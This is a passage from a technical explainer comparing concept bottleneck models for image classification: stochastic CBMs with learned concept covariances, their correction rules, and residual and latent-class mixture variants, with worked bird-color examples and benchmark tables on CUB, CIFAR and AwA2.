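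The dependence between logits is linear. Vandenhirtz and colleagues consider this an advantage over the chain's small networks, since a linear model is less likely to overfit and scales better to many concepts. However, a Gaussian describes dependence only between pairs of concepts. It can make two leg colors unlikely to occur together, but it can't guarantee that exactly one of three colors is present.

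### Learning a covariance from zeros and ones

The probability of a whole concept vector is an integral over all possible logits. It has no closed form, so SCBM averages over $M$ draws:

$$-\log p(c \mid x) \approx -\log \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \prod_{i=1}^{C} p\big(c_i \mid \eta_i^{(m)}\big).$$

The model multiplies the concept probabilities within each draw, then averages the products over the draws. In the warbler example, this gives a probability of 0.19 that both parts are yellow. Averaging each concept's probability before multiplying would give $0.40^2$, or 0.16, whatever the covariance. The concept labels can inform the covariance only through differences between these two calculations.

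Park points out that the estimate is biased. The logarithm of an average over a few draws is too low on average, so the estimated loss is too high. Suppose a draw gives the true concepts a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, each half the time. The correct loss is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69, but the average loss is 1.20 with one draw and 0.95 with two. With one draw, any variance in the logits raises the expected concept loss, so training would shrink the covariance to zero. More draws reduce the bias, and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses 100. With 112 concepts, though, the product of the concept probabilities can differ by orders of magnitude between draws, so a few draws may dominate the average.

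SCBM has a hard bottleneck, which creates another difficulty. A coin toss has no useful gradient, since a tiny change in a logit almost never changes the outcome. SCBM therefore draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and sets

$$c_i = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \eta_i + \ln\frac{u}{1-u} > 0,$$

which happens with probability $\sigma(\eta_i)$. To compute gradients, it replaces this step by the smooth function $\sigma\big((\eta_i + \ln\frac{u}{1-u})/\tau\big)$, where $\tau$ controls the steepness. The label predictor always receives zeros and ones, while the gradients come from the smooth version. This "straight-through" method is approximate, but it allows joint training of both predictors, which was impractical for the autoregressive chain.

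The full loss adds the label loss and a penalty on the inverse of the covariance matrix, called the precision matrix:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{concepts}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda_2 \sum_{i \neq j} \big|(\Sigma^{-1})_{ij}\big| .$$

A zero in the precision matrix means that two logits are independent once all the other logits are known. Suppose the color of each part of a bird depends only on its primary color. All the parts then covary, so the covariance matrix has no zeros, but the precision matrix links each part only to the primary color. The penalty favors this kind of sparsity without ruling out widespread correlation. Vandenhirtz and colleagues took the idea from the graphical lasso, a standard method for estimating sparse networks of variables. Their published formula omits the absolute value. Taken literally, it would reward negative entries, such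 as the −2.2 between breast and belly in the example. But they call the term a penalty, and Marcou and colleagues include the absolute value.

### One covariance for all images or one for each

SCBM comes in two versions. The global version learns one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the whole dataset, which a user can display as a map of related concepts. The amortized version has the network compute $\Sigma(x)$ for every image. Even with a global matrix, the dependence among the binary concepts varies between images, because correlation between logits has little effect on the concepts when the logits' means are far from zero. But a global matrix can't correlate the breast and belly logits for one group of birds and not for another. Vandenhirtz and colleagues recommend the amortized version unless fixed dependencies are a reasonable assumption.

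The original SCBM experiments used synthetic data, CUB and CIFAR-10. Park reran SCBM with similar results and added CIFAR-100. Park's runs gave these accuracies before any correction:

| Data | Accuracy | Hard CBM | Global SCBM | Amortized SCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Concepts | 61.5% | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| | Label | 58.8% | 58.1% | 59.1% |
| CUB | Concepts | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| | Label | 67.3% | 67.7% | 69.9% |
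| CIFAR-10 | Concepts | 85.4% | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| | Label | 68.8% | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Concepts | 84.4% | 84.8% | 84.9% |
| | Label | 38.0% | 39.8% | 38.2% |

The amortized version gains more than two percentage points in label accuracy on CUB and CIFAR-10, while concept accuracy, as expected, hardly changes. The effect of the covariance is clearer in the joint negative log-likelihood, which on CUB falls from 16.6 for the hard CBM to 13.0 with a global matrix and 9.2 with an amortized one. The differences in label accuracy on the synthetic data are uninformative because the results vary by about six points between seeds.

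The global version clearly outperforms the amortized one only on CIFAR-100, and only in label accuracy. With 892 concepts, an amortized matrix has 398,278 separate entries for each image, which the network must learn to predict from 45,000 training images, while the global version learns a single set for all images. Its lead on this dataset persisted when Park removed 30% to 70% of the training concept labels.

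The global version does not perform best on the synthetic data, even though the generator uses one fixed covariance matrix, possibly because the dependence that remains after the model has processed an input can still vary from input to input. On CUB, a global matrix can lower label accuracy. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) measured a label accuracy of 65.5% for the global version, 67.4% for the standard CBM and 68.6% for the amortized version.

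### From an answer to a logit

Let $S$ be the set of corrected concepts and $R$ the rest. If the user could state the true logits $\eta_S'$, the update would follow from a property of Gaussians. Subtract from the remaining logits the part that $\eta_S$ predicts:

$$r = \eta_R - \Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\eta_S .$$

The covariance between $r$ and $\eta_S$ is $\Sigma_{RS} - \Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{SS}$, which is zero. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so learning $\eta_S$ leaves the distribution of $r$ unchanged. Adding the predicted part back at its new value gives the update formula from the ProbCBM example, now for several corrections at once:

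$$\bar\mu_R = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(\eta_S' - \mu_S), \qquad \bar\Sigma_{RR} = \Sigma_{RR} - \Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{SR} .$$

The model then draws the remaining concepts from this distribution. The label predictor receives the user's zeros and ones for the corrected concepts, so the substituted logits $\eta_S'$ affect only the remaining concepts.

Koh and colleagues' rule for soft CBMs, based on the 5th and 95th percentiles, would supply such logits, but it can violate two requirements that Vandenhirtz and colleagues set. The first is that a correction must never make the corrected value less likely. Suppose the 95th percentile for "yellow breast" is a logit of 3, and the model predicts 3.5 for a bird. When the user confirms the yellow breast, the rule lowers its logit by 0.5. With a covariance of 0.8, this also lowers the logit for "yellow belly" by 0.4, although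 the confirmation is evidence for a yellow belly. The problem is worse for rare concepts, because if fewer than 5% of the training images show a concept, the 95th percentile may well be the prediction for an image without it.

The shift $|\eta_i' - \mu_i|$ must also not be too large, or it would override everything the model inferred from the image about the remaining concepts.

SCBM satisfies both by choosing the logits that make the user's answers most likely, within limits:

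$$\eta_S' = \arg\max_{\eta_S}\, \log p(c_S \mid \eta_S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad (\eta_S - \mu_S)^{\top}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(\eta_S - \mu_S) \le \chi^2_{|S|,\,0.99},$$

with the further condition that a logit may only rise if the concept is present and only fall if it is absent. The inequality defines a region that contains 99% of the logits the model would draw for these concepts. For a single concept with standard deviation $s_i$, the solution is always the end of the interval, $\mu_i \pm 2.58\,s_i$, because the likelihood of a "yes" keeps growing with the logit.

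When a user corrects several concepts, the region accounts for the correlations between them. In the example, confirming both a yellow breast and a yellow belly raises each logit by 2.88. Confirming the breast but rejecting the belly raises the breast's logit by only about 1.4 and lowers the belly's by about 0.5, because such opposite shifts are improbable under the model. In general, SCBM has to solve an optimization problem for each image and correction step, which makes corrections slow.

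### Confirming the yellow breast

Return to the warbler with both means at −0.5, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Before any correction, each concept has a probability of about 0.40. The user confirms that the breast is yellow. SCBM moves the breast's logit to

$$\eta'_{\text{breast}} = -0.5 + 2.58 = 2.08,$$

and the belly's logit gets a new mean and variance:

$$\bar\mu_{\text{belly}} = -0.5 + 0.8 \times 2.58 = 1.56, \qquad \bar\Sigma_{\text{belly}} = 1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36 .$$

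Averaging the sigmoid over this distribution gives a yellow belly a probability of 0.81.

Park objects that this is not what the model's own distribution implies. The user did not report a logit of 2.08, only that the concept is present. Conditioning on that answer means averaging over all logits, weighted by how well they explain it:

$$p(\text{belly} \mid x, \text{breast}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\eta_{\text{breast}})\,\sigma(\eta_{\text{belly}})]}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\eta_{\text{breast}})]} \approx \frac{0.191}{0.398} \approx 0.48 .$$

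The exact update therefore raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.48, and SCBM raises it to 0.81.

The gap arises because a "yes" is only weak evidence that the logit was high. Even a logit of −0.5 produces a "yes" 38% of the time. The breast's logit rises by only 0.5 when averaged over the values that could have led to the answer, and the belly's mean logit rises by 0.4. SCBM raises the breast's logit by five times as much, to a value that the model would exceed in only one of 200 draws. The separate coin tosses also weaken the link between the two concepts. Even if their logits were always identical, the exact probability of a yellow belly would rise only to 0.50.

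Larger variances strengthen the exact update, but it remains weaker than the update from SCBM's rule. With variances of 100 and the same correlation of 0.8, exact conditioning gives about 0.78, while SCBM's rule gives more than 0.99.

### Is the stronger update justified?

For an update to be consistent, the model's current probability for the belly must equal the average of its probabilities after each possible answer, weighted by how likely the answers are. The probabilities in the figure that Vandenhirtz and colleagues use to introduce SCBM don't meet this condition. For a yellow warbler, the model gives "yellow primary color" a probability of 0.40, "yellow crown" 0.39 and "brown wing" 0.82. After the user confirms the primary color, the probability of "yellow crown" rises to 0.93 and that of "brown wing" drops to 0.11. The probability of the correct species rises from 0.32 to 0.73.

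The new value for the crown is consistent with the model's earlier predictions, but the new value for the wing is not. If brown wings have a probability of 0.82 and a yellow primary color has a probability of 0.40, the two must occur together with a probability of at least 0.22. Given a yellow primary color, the probability of brown wings is therefore at least 0.22/0.40 = 0.55, and no joint distribution of the concepts with these probabilities allows a drop to 0.11. The lower value may well still be right for this bird.

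Another problem is that the size of the shift does not depend on how surprising the answer was. Suppose the breast's logit has a mean of 4.5 instead of −0.5, so the model already gives a yellow breast a probability of 0.98. Exact conditioning on a "yes" leaves the belly's probability at about 0.40, since the answer adds little information. SCBM still raises the breast's logit by 2.58 standard deviations and the belly's probability to 0.81. An amortized covariance could prevent this by setting the correlation near zero whenever the breast's predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, but training on the concept labels does little to encourage this, because the correlation barely affects the concept loss in such cases.

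The 99% level is also a choice. At 95%, the belly in the original example would go to 0.73, and a level of about 40% would reproduce the exact result.

One argument for the stronger update is that the fitted Gaussian may understate how closely the real concepts are related. Predicting 0.81 for a yellow belly gives a lower expected log loss than predicting 0.48 if more than about two thirds of such yellow-breasted birds have yellow bellies. CUB labels concepts by species, so the real share could easily be above two thirds. If the Gaussian is right and the share is 48%, the stronger update has an expected loss of 0.97, which is worse than the 0.71 from no update at all. Another reason for a strong update applies when the user intervenes only if the model is wrong. Mistakes occur in clusters, so an error about the breast suggests that the model has misread the whole bird.

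Both considerations depend on the data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Park found that SCBM's label accuracy fell after the first few corrections, and attributed this to large shifts that move other concepts in the wrong direction.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared four rules on CUB for choosing the substituted logit. The "hard" rule uses a logit that corresponds to near certainty, another sets the probability to 0.95 or 0.05, and the other two use the training percentiles and the confidence region. The table shows the intervention AUC when the user corrects the most uncertain concept first and when the user picks concepts at random.

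| Rule | Global, uncertain first | Global, random | Amortized, uncertain first | Amortized, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 96.7% | 90.9% | 96.5% | 92.3% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 94.5% | 83.9% | 96.5% | 91.0% |
| Training percentiles | 95.7% | 90.1% | 96.5% | 92.3% |
| Confidence region | 96.3% | 89.6% | 96.6% | 92.0% |

The confidence region does not clearly improve label accuracy. With an amortized covariance and interventions on uncertain concepts first, the four rules perform almost equally. The hard rule, which does not require shifts to be moderate, is best or nearly best in every column, so strong updates do no visible harm on CUB.

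The low value of 83.9% supports the other requirement. A randomly chosen concept often already has a predicted probability above 0.95 or below 0.05, so this rule moves it in the wrong direction, back toward 0.5, and shifts related concepts too. Averaged over all correction steps, concept accuracy was 91.5%, lower than the 94.5% with no corrections. However, the rule did not cause a similarly large drop when Hoffmann and colleagues added a covariance to an existing CBM, so the wrong direction may not be the whole explanation.

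None of the four rules conditions exactly, since exact conditioning has no closed form for Gaussian logits. The sample weights that Havasi and colleagues use for the autoregressive chain would approximate it, with the same weakness when the model is confidently wrong. Comparing this weighting with the confidence region in the same trained SCBM would show whether the stronger update helps or whether the benefit comes from the covariance alone.

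### Adding a covariance to a trained model

SCBM requires training a new model, which may not be possible if compute is limited or the old model is already approved for use. The post-hoc SCBM of Hoffmann and colleagues freezes all the parameters of an existing hard CBM. The CBM's logits serve as the means, and a small added module learns the covariance using the ordinary SCBM loss. Switching the module off restores the original predictions, which Hoffmann and colleagues consider valuable in fields like medicine, where a regulator may have tested the CBM.

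A second version includes corrections in training. For each training image, the procedure picks a fifth of the concepts at random, sets them to their true values by the hard rule, updates the rest and then computes the loss. It repeats this 20 times per image in every epoch and averages the results. This trains the covariance under the conditions in which the model will use it, whereas the ordinary loss involves no corrections.

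Hoffmann and colleagues tested both versions on CUB, with corrections in order of uncertainty.

| Model (global covariance) | Label accuracy | Intervention AUC | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 67.4% | 95.5% | 7,204 s |
| SCBM | 65.5% | 96.7% | 8,134 s |
| Post-hoc SCBM | 68.4% | 96.8% | 740 s |
| Post-hoc SCBM, trained with corrections | 68.2% | 97.0% | 14,084 s |

The added module raises label accuracy by one point, even though the logits and the label predictor are unchanged. Part of this gain may come from making individual concept predictions less confident, rather than from modeling the dependence between concepts, because a spread in the logits pulls each concept's probability toward 0.5. Testing a version with variances but no covariances would separate the two effects.

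The gain under corrections is easier to interpret, since a correction in the original CBM can't change any other concept. However, the post-hoc version without correction training performs worse than a fully trained SCBM over the first few corrections. This part of the curve matters most because users are likely to make only a few corrections, but the AUC doesn't show it separately.

The training time of 740 seconds counts only the added module. Including the CBM brings the total to 7,944 seconds, barely less than training an SCBM from scratch, so the method saves much time only if the CBM already exists. The version with correction training takes longer to train than a full SCBM.

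A covariance learned with correction training also depends on the correction rule used in training. When Hoffmann and colleagues replaced the hard rule at test time, the AUC fell from 97.1% to 93.8% with the confidence region and to 90.4% with the training percentiles, both below the plain CBM. With random corrections, the AUC was 88.5% even under the hard rule, slightly below the CBM's 89.3%. An amortized covariance without correction training reached 68.7% label accuracy and 96.7% AUC, about the same as its global counterpart. These results are all from CUB, where the concepts are unusually dependent.

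### Corrections that reach unnamed variables

Both models assume that the listed concepts are enough to predict the label. If they aren't, a hard bottleneck limits accuracy however well it models the dependence between concepts. A common remedy is a residual channel, a set of extra variables with no assigned meaning that pass further information to the label predictor. In earlier designs, correcting a concept doesn't change these variables. If they also encode that the bird looks black, they still push the prediction toward black species after the user has confirmed that the bird is yellow.

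The residual SCBM of Marcou and colleagues places the residual logits in the same Gaussian as the concept logits:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \eta_c \\ \eta_r \end{pmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\left( \begin{pmatrix} \mu_c(x) \\ \mu_r(x) \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} \Sigma_{cc}(x) & \Sigma_{cr}(x) \\ \Sigma_{rc}(x) & \Sigma_{rr}(x) \end{pmatrix} \right).$$

The model has 20 residual variables by default. It converts their logits to binary values by the same Bernoulli sampling and passes these values to the linear label predictor along with the concepts. If the user corrects all concepts, the residual means shift by $\Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}(\eta_c' - \mu_c)$. Correcting a subset shifts them similarly. Marcou and colleagues set the corrected concept logits $\eta_c'$ using the training percentiles instead of the confidence region.

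The residual variables have no labels, so the label predictor might rely on them and ignore the concepts. To counteract this, training includes an additional loss that penalizes wrong label predictions when all concepts are set to their true values and the residual variables are updated accordingly. The label predictor therefore also learns from the inputs it will receive after all concepts are corrected.

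To test the model on incomplete concept sets, Marcou and colleagues reduced CUB from 112 concepts to 22 and AwA2 from 85 to 9. The label accuracies before any correction are averages over three runs.

| Model | CUB | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2 | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| SCBM | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| CEM | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
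| Residual SCBM without the additional loss | 70.9% | 64.4% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual SCBM | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Network without concepts | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |

The residual variables add little when the concept set is complete, but when it is incomplete they recover most of what the hard bottleneck loses, about 19 percentage points on CUB and 23 on AwA2. On the reduced CUB, the residual SCBM beats the network without concepts, though that network was trained without concept labels and its last hidden layer had only 42 units, to match the size of the bottleneck.

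The table involves no corrections, so these gains come from the extra capacity and not from passing corrections on. On AwA2 with nine concepts, a linear classifier given the true concepts reaches only 76.2%, so the 91.8% must come largely from information outside them. Twenty binary variables can form about a million patterns, more than enough to encode 50 animal classes or 200 bird species, so leakage is an obvious concern.

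When Marcou and colleagues used 500 residual variables without the additional loss, correcting concepts on the reduced CUB hardly changed label accuracy. With the loss, the model responded to corrections about as well as it did with 20 residual variables. After a full correction, its label accuracy exceeded 90%, compared with 84.9% for a linear classifier on the 22 true concepts, so the residual variables still contributed useful information.

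It is less clear how much of this is due to the covariance between concepts and residual variables. The additional loss could make the label predictor respond to corrected concepts even if the residual variables never changed, and Marcou and colleagues report no version with this covariance set to zero. They also note that concepts and residual variables may vary together across images through their means, yet have little covariance for any single image. A correction changes the residual variables only through the covariance for that image, so a residual variable could duplicate a concept almost perfectly and still not change when the user corrects the concept.

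On AwA2, the first corrections slightly worsened the residual SCBM's concept predictions, and the plain SCBM showed a similar dip on the complete concept set. The percentile rule may be responsible. These models rank the concepts almost perfectly before any correction, so they usually already predict a randomly chosen concept correctly and confidently. Correcting such a concept with the percentile rule can shift its logit, and the logits correlated with it, in the wrong direction.

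## Mixtures of concept profiles and exact conditioning

SCBM can't condition exactly on a user's answer because the integral over its Gaussian logits has no closed form. The latent class concept bottleneck model (LC-CBM), which Park proposed in November 2026, uses a distribution that Bayes' rule can update with a few multiplications. LC-CBM assumes that every image belongs to one of a limited number of types, each with a typical combination of concepts. CUB fits this assumption almost perfectly because of how its labels were made, but other data fit it less well.

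### An unobserved class behind the concepts

A latent class is a category $z$ that nobody observes or labels. Each of the $K$ latent classes has a concept profile, for example "black wings and a black body". The model first estimates from the photograph how probable each latent class is, and calls this weight $\pi_k(x)$. Within a latent class it treats the concepts as independent, so the probability of a whole concept vector is a weighted sum of products:

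$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x) \prod_{j=1}^{C} p_{kj}(x)^{c_j}\,\big(1 - p_{kj}(x)\big)^{1-c_j}, \qquad p_{kj}(x) = \sigma\big(\mu_j(x) + b_{kj}\big).$$

Here $\mu_j(x)$ is the ordinary logit of concept $j$, and $b_{kj}$ raises or lowers it in latent class $k$. These adjustments are the same for all images, as is the covariance in the global SCBM, but the weights $\pi_k(x)$ depend on the image. With $K = 1$ the formula reduces to the standard CBM.

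Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) had already used this mixture distribution in *Conditional Bernoulli Mixtures for Multi-label Classification* to predict sets of labels. They point out that it includes, as special cases, the classic methods of predicting each label independently and treating each combination of labels as its own class.

LC-CBM has a hard bottleneck with a linear label predictor. For each latent class, it draws ten concept vectors, averages their label predictions, and combines the averages using the weights. The label prediction is therefore a sampling estimate, even though the concept probabilities are exact.

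### Conditioning by reweighting

Suppose the half-hidden warbler has weight 0.3 on a mostly yellow latent class and weight 0.7 on a class with little yellow. Yellow breast and yellow belly each have probability 0.9 in the first class and 0.1 in the second. Before any correction, the probability of a yellow belly is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$.

The user now confirms that the breast is yellow. The first class gave this answer a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.1, so the weights become

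$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.34} \approx 0.79 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.34} \approx 0.21,$$

and the probability of a yellow belly rises to $0.79 \times 0.9 + 0.21 \times 0.1$, or about 0.74.

The same calculation works for any set $S$ of corrected concepts. Let $L_k$ be the probability that latent class $k$ gives to the user's answers $c_S'$. Because the concepts are independent within a class, $L_k$ is a simple product, and

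$$L_k = \prod_{j \in S} p_{kj}^{\,c_j'}(1-p_{kj})^{1-c_j'}, \qquad \pi_k' = \frac{\pi_k L_k}{\sum_l \pi_l L_l}, \qquad p(c_i = 1 \mid x, c_S') = \sum_k \pi_k'\, p_{ki} .$$

Park's proof splits the product for each latent class into factors for the corrected concepts and factors for the remaining concepts. The product of the remaining factors sums to 1 over all possible values of those concepts, which leaves $\pi_k L_k$ as the joint probability of the class and the answers. Bayes' rule then gives the new weights. The factors for the remaining concepts do not change, so the result is a mixture of the same form.

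Each further correction multiplies each weight by one number, which takes $O(K)$ operations. Recomputing the remaining concepts takes $O(KC)$ more, or about 22,000 multiplications for 200 latent classes and 112 bird concepts. The corrections can come in any order, whereas the autoregressive chain needs importance sampling whenever a correction concerns a later concept.

The update also avoids the inconsistencies of SCBM's rule. If the user had denied the yellow breast, the probability of a yellow belly would have dropped to 0.14. The average over both answers, weighted by their probabilities, equals the original 0.34. An answer that was already likely changes the other probabilities little. If the yellow class had started with a weight of 0.98, confirming the breast would have raised the probability of a yellow belly only from 0.88 to 0.90.

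Users make mistakes, and the formula can allow for them. If a user errs with probability $\varepsilon$, the probability of a "yes" in latent class $k$ is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{kj} + \varepsilon\,(1-p_{kj}) .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this gives 0.74 in the yellow class and 0.26 in the other. The probability of the yellow class then rises only from 0.30 to 0.55, and that of a yellow belly from 0.34 to about 0.54. The designer has to know the error rate, or at least guess it well.

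The conditioning is exact given the mixture, but the mixture itself can be wrong. If only half of such yellow-breasted birds have yellow bellies, 0.74 is too high even though it was computed exactly. The profiles also limit how much a correction can change other concepts. In this example, the probability of a yellow belly can't exceed 0.9, however many other yellow parts the user confirms.

### Training and starting values

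The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \hat p(y \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log p(c \mid x) \;-\; \alpha \log p(y \mid c) .$$

The second term is the exact concept loss. The first term uses the sampled label prediction $\hat p$, so it has the kind of bias that Park criticizes in SCBM's concept loss, though with 200 latent classes it averages over 2,000 draws.

The third, auxiliary term trains the label predictor on the true concepts, which are the input it receives once a user has corrected every concept. On CIFAR-10, the term raised intervention AUC from 82.7% to 84.5% for LC-CBM and from 83.0% to 84.0% for the amortized SCBM, but the main comparison uses the term only for LC-CBM. LC-CBM leads by 0.5 points when both models use the term and trails by 0.3 points when neither does.

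Reducing the concept weight $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1 raised label accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 75.0% and lowered concept accuracy by 0.4 points. The main comparison reports a label accuracy of 71.5%, which suggests a weight of 1, even though Park's stated rule was to choose the settings with the best label accuracy on validation data.

With many latent classes, training can go badly from random starting values, so LC-CBM first runs expectation-maximization (EM). EM alternates between estimating how likely each training image is to belong to each latent class and recomputing each class's share of the images and its concept frequencies. It uses only the concept labels, not the pixels or the species. The logits of the concept frequencies become the starting values of $b_{kj}$, and the logarithms of the shares set the starting weights. All weights that depend on the image start near zero,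 so the network begins with the groups that EM found and learns when to depart from them.

### Why the bird data suit the model

CUB contains at most 200 different concept vectors, because Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same vector. A latent class can reproduce any single vector by giving every concept a probability near 0 or 1. With 200 latent classes, the largest number Park tried, each species can have its own class. The mixture can then represent CUB's concept labels almost perfectly, and estimating the weights $\pi_k(x)$ amounts to classifying the species.

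The joint negative log-likelihood on CUB is 1.2 for LC-CBM and 9.2 for the amortized SCBM. This means LC-CBM typically gives the entire correct vector a probability of about 0.3, while SCBM gives it about 1 in 10,000. But a mixture that gave each of the 200 species' vectors equal probability, whatever the photograph, would score $\ln 200$, or about 5.3. Much of LC-CBM's advantage therefore comes from concentrating probability on the vectors that occur in the data. SCBM's 9.2 is also a sampling estimate, and such estimates tend to be too high.

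Park finds that the latent classes group birds by appearance rather than by taxonomy. One class contains blackbirds, a grackle, a cowbird, a crow and an ani, all uniformly black, and another contains several gulls and the Laysan albatross. Still, 56% of the images in the first class show a single species, Brewer's blackbird. The concept loss doesn't use species labels, but on CUB the concept vector nearly determines the species.

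On the other datasets, the concepts vary within each label and the improvement is smaller. LC-CBM's joint negative log-likelihood is 33.2 on CIFAR-10, against 37.2 for the better SCBM, and 225 on CIFAR-100, against 240. LC-CBM also fits the synthetic data better (53 against 65), although the logits there come from a Gaussian. Its label accuracy is 2.5 points higher than the better SCBM's on CUB and at most 0.6 points higher on the other three datasets.

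### How many latent classes are enough

Park varied $K$ on two datasets and kept all other settings fixed. The AUC for CIFAR-100 covers only the first 100 corrections.

| Latent classes | CIFAR-10: joint negative log-likelihood | Label accuracy | AUC | CIFAR-100: joint negative log-likelihood | Label accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0 | 69.2% | 83.0% | 304.7 | 35.8% | 44.8% |
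| 10 | 36.3 | 70.8% | 84.0% | 245.9 | 38.6% | 48.9% |
| 50 | 34.3 | 70.3% | 84.0% | 233.1 | 38.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 | 33.5 | 71.4% | 84.3% | 228.9 | 39.5% | 50.9% |
| 200 | 33.2 | 71.2% | 84.5% | 224.7 | 40.2% | 51.2% |

With ten latent classes, the model achieves about 70% of the total improvement in concept likelihood on both datasets. This likelihood is the clearest evidence that modeling dependence helps, because it involves no sampling. The label results reflect both the modeling of dependence and the number of samples. The model draws ten concept vectors per latent class, so the version with one class learns to predict labels from 10 draws and the version with 200 learns from 2,000. All versions also use settings tuned for the full model, which may be why the single-class version reaches only 35.8% on CIFAR-100, while a separately tuned hard CBM reaches 38.0%.

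### Computing cost

Park timed the concept layers of three models on the same graphics card. A correction step here means revealing ten concepts for each of 512 images and predicting the labels again.

| Concepts | Model | Parameters | Training step | Correction step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Hard CBM | 25.7K | 5 ms | 0.8 ms |
| | Amortized SCBM | 1.32M | 10 ms | 673 ms |
| | LC-CBM, $K = 10$ | 29.3K | 11 ms | 1.1 ms |
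| 300 | Hard CBM | 77.1K | 3 ms | 1.0 ms |
| | Amortized SCBM | 11.7M | 14 ms | 725 ms |
| | LC-CBM, $K = 10$ | 82.7K | 11 ms | 1.4 ms |
| 900 | Hard CBM | 231K | 6 ms | 1.7 ms |
| | Amortized SCBM | 104M | 68 ms | 1,189 ms |
| | LC-CBM, $K = 10$ | 243K | 11 ms | 2.8 ms |

The amortized SCBM is so large because a covariance matrix for 900 concepts has about 405,000 distinct entries, and the network uses 257 parameters to predict each one from its 256 features. A global SCBM would store the 405,000 entries once, so most of this size disadvantage is specific to the amortized version.

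The table shows LC-CBM with 10 latent classes, but several of its best results use 200. With 200 classes and 900 concepts, the layer would have about 463,000 parameters, still a tiny fraction of 104 million. Training time would be affected more than parameter count, because the number of sampled concept vectors grows in proportion to $K$.

SCBM's corrections are slow mainly because Vandenhirtz and colleagues use optimization to choose the substituted logits. Hoffmann and colleagues tested simpler rules on CUB that need no optimization and gave similar label accuracy with an amortized covariance, so an SCBM could be much faster. Even the slow version takes little more than a second for 512 images, which matters more for large simulations than for someone correcting one photograph.

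### Latent classes in a concept embedding model

The mixture can also supply concept probabilities to other models. LC-CEM keeps CEM's "present" and "absent" embeddings for each concept and mixes them using the probabilities from the latent classes. When a user corrects one concept, the weights of the latent classes change, which changes the mixed embeddings of all other concepts.

On CUB, this raised CEM's label accuracy from 69.6% to 71.1% and its intervention AUC from 87.5% to 99.3%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.4% and AUC from 79.1% to 87.2%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy changed little, from 42.4% to 41.9%, but AUC rose from 44.3% to 53.3%.

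The latent classes probably contribute less than the gains in AUC suggest, because Park trained CEM without RandInt. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that CEM responds significantly better to corrections when training includes RandInt. Without RandInt, CEM's AUC on CUB was well below the hard CBM's 96.0%, even though the hard CBM doesn't propagate corrections. A comparison in which both CEM and LC-CEM use RandInt would show how much propagation adds.

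### Training with few concept labels

Concept labels are expensive, and a mixture model can easily handle missing ones. Leaving their factors out of the product gives the exact likelihood of the remaining labels. Those labels still provide evidence about the latent class, and through it about the missing concepts.

Park removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the training concept labels at random on CUB, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. LC-CBM had the best label accuracy in eight of the nine cases. On CUB with 70% missing, it scored 65.6% and the amortized SCBM scored 67.3%. Both SCBMs also had a higher intervention AUC than LC-CBM on CIFAR-100 with 70% missing. Removing labels from CUB loses less information than the percentages suggest, because each species has about 24 training photographs with identical concept labels. Even with 70% removed, about seven photographs per species still have a label for any given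 concept.

A second experiment kept far fewer labels and processed the images with a frozen CLIP network. It included the label-free CBM, a 2023 model that passes continuous CLIP-based scores to the label predictor. The table shows label accuracy before correction and after 50 corrections in random order.

| Data | Labels kept | LC-CBM | Hard CBM | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All | 87.7% → 89.9% | 86.8% → 89.3% | 86.7% → 77.8% |
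| | 3% | 87.9% → 87.5% | 87.4% → 88.5% | 84.8% → 75.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | All | 65.5% → 67.5% | 62.0% → 64.0% | 64.8% → 61.2% |
| | 3% | 59.2% → 60.1% | 57.6% → 58.1% | 62.3% → 59.5% |

With 3% of the labels on CIFAR-100, the label-free CBM is the most accurate model before any corrections and after 10, but LC-CBM is slightly better after 50. On CIFAR-10, 50 true corrections make LC-CBM slightly less accurate, while the hard CBM improves and overtakes it. The problem may lie in how LC-CBM's label predictor uses the corrected values rather than in how corrections propagate to other concepts, because after 20 corrections LC-CBM still ranked the uncorrected concepts better than the hard CBM did, with an AUROC of 0.933 against 0.920.

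How the labels are spread across images also matters. On CIFAR-100, the hard CBM's accuracy before correction was 60.3% when Park kept a random tenth of all concept labels, but 53.7% when Park kept all the concept labels for a tenth of the images. LC-CBM's accuracy hardly differed, at 60.9% and 61.2% respectively.

### What a mixture cannot express cheaply

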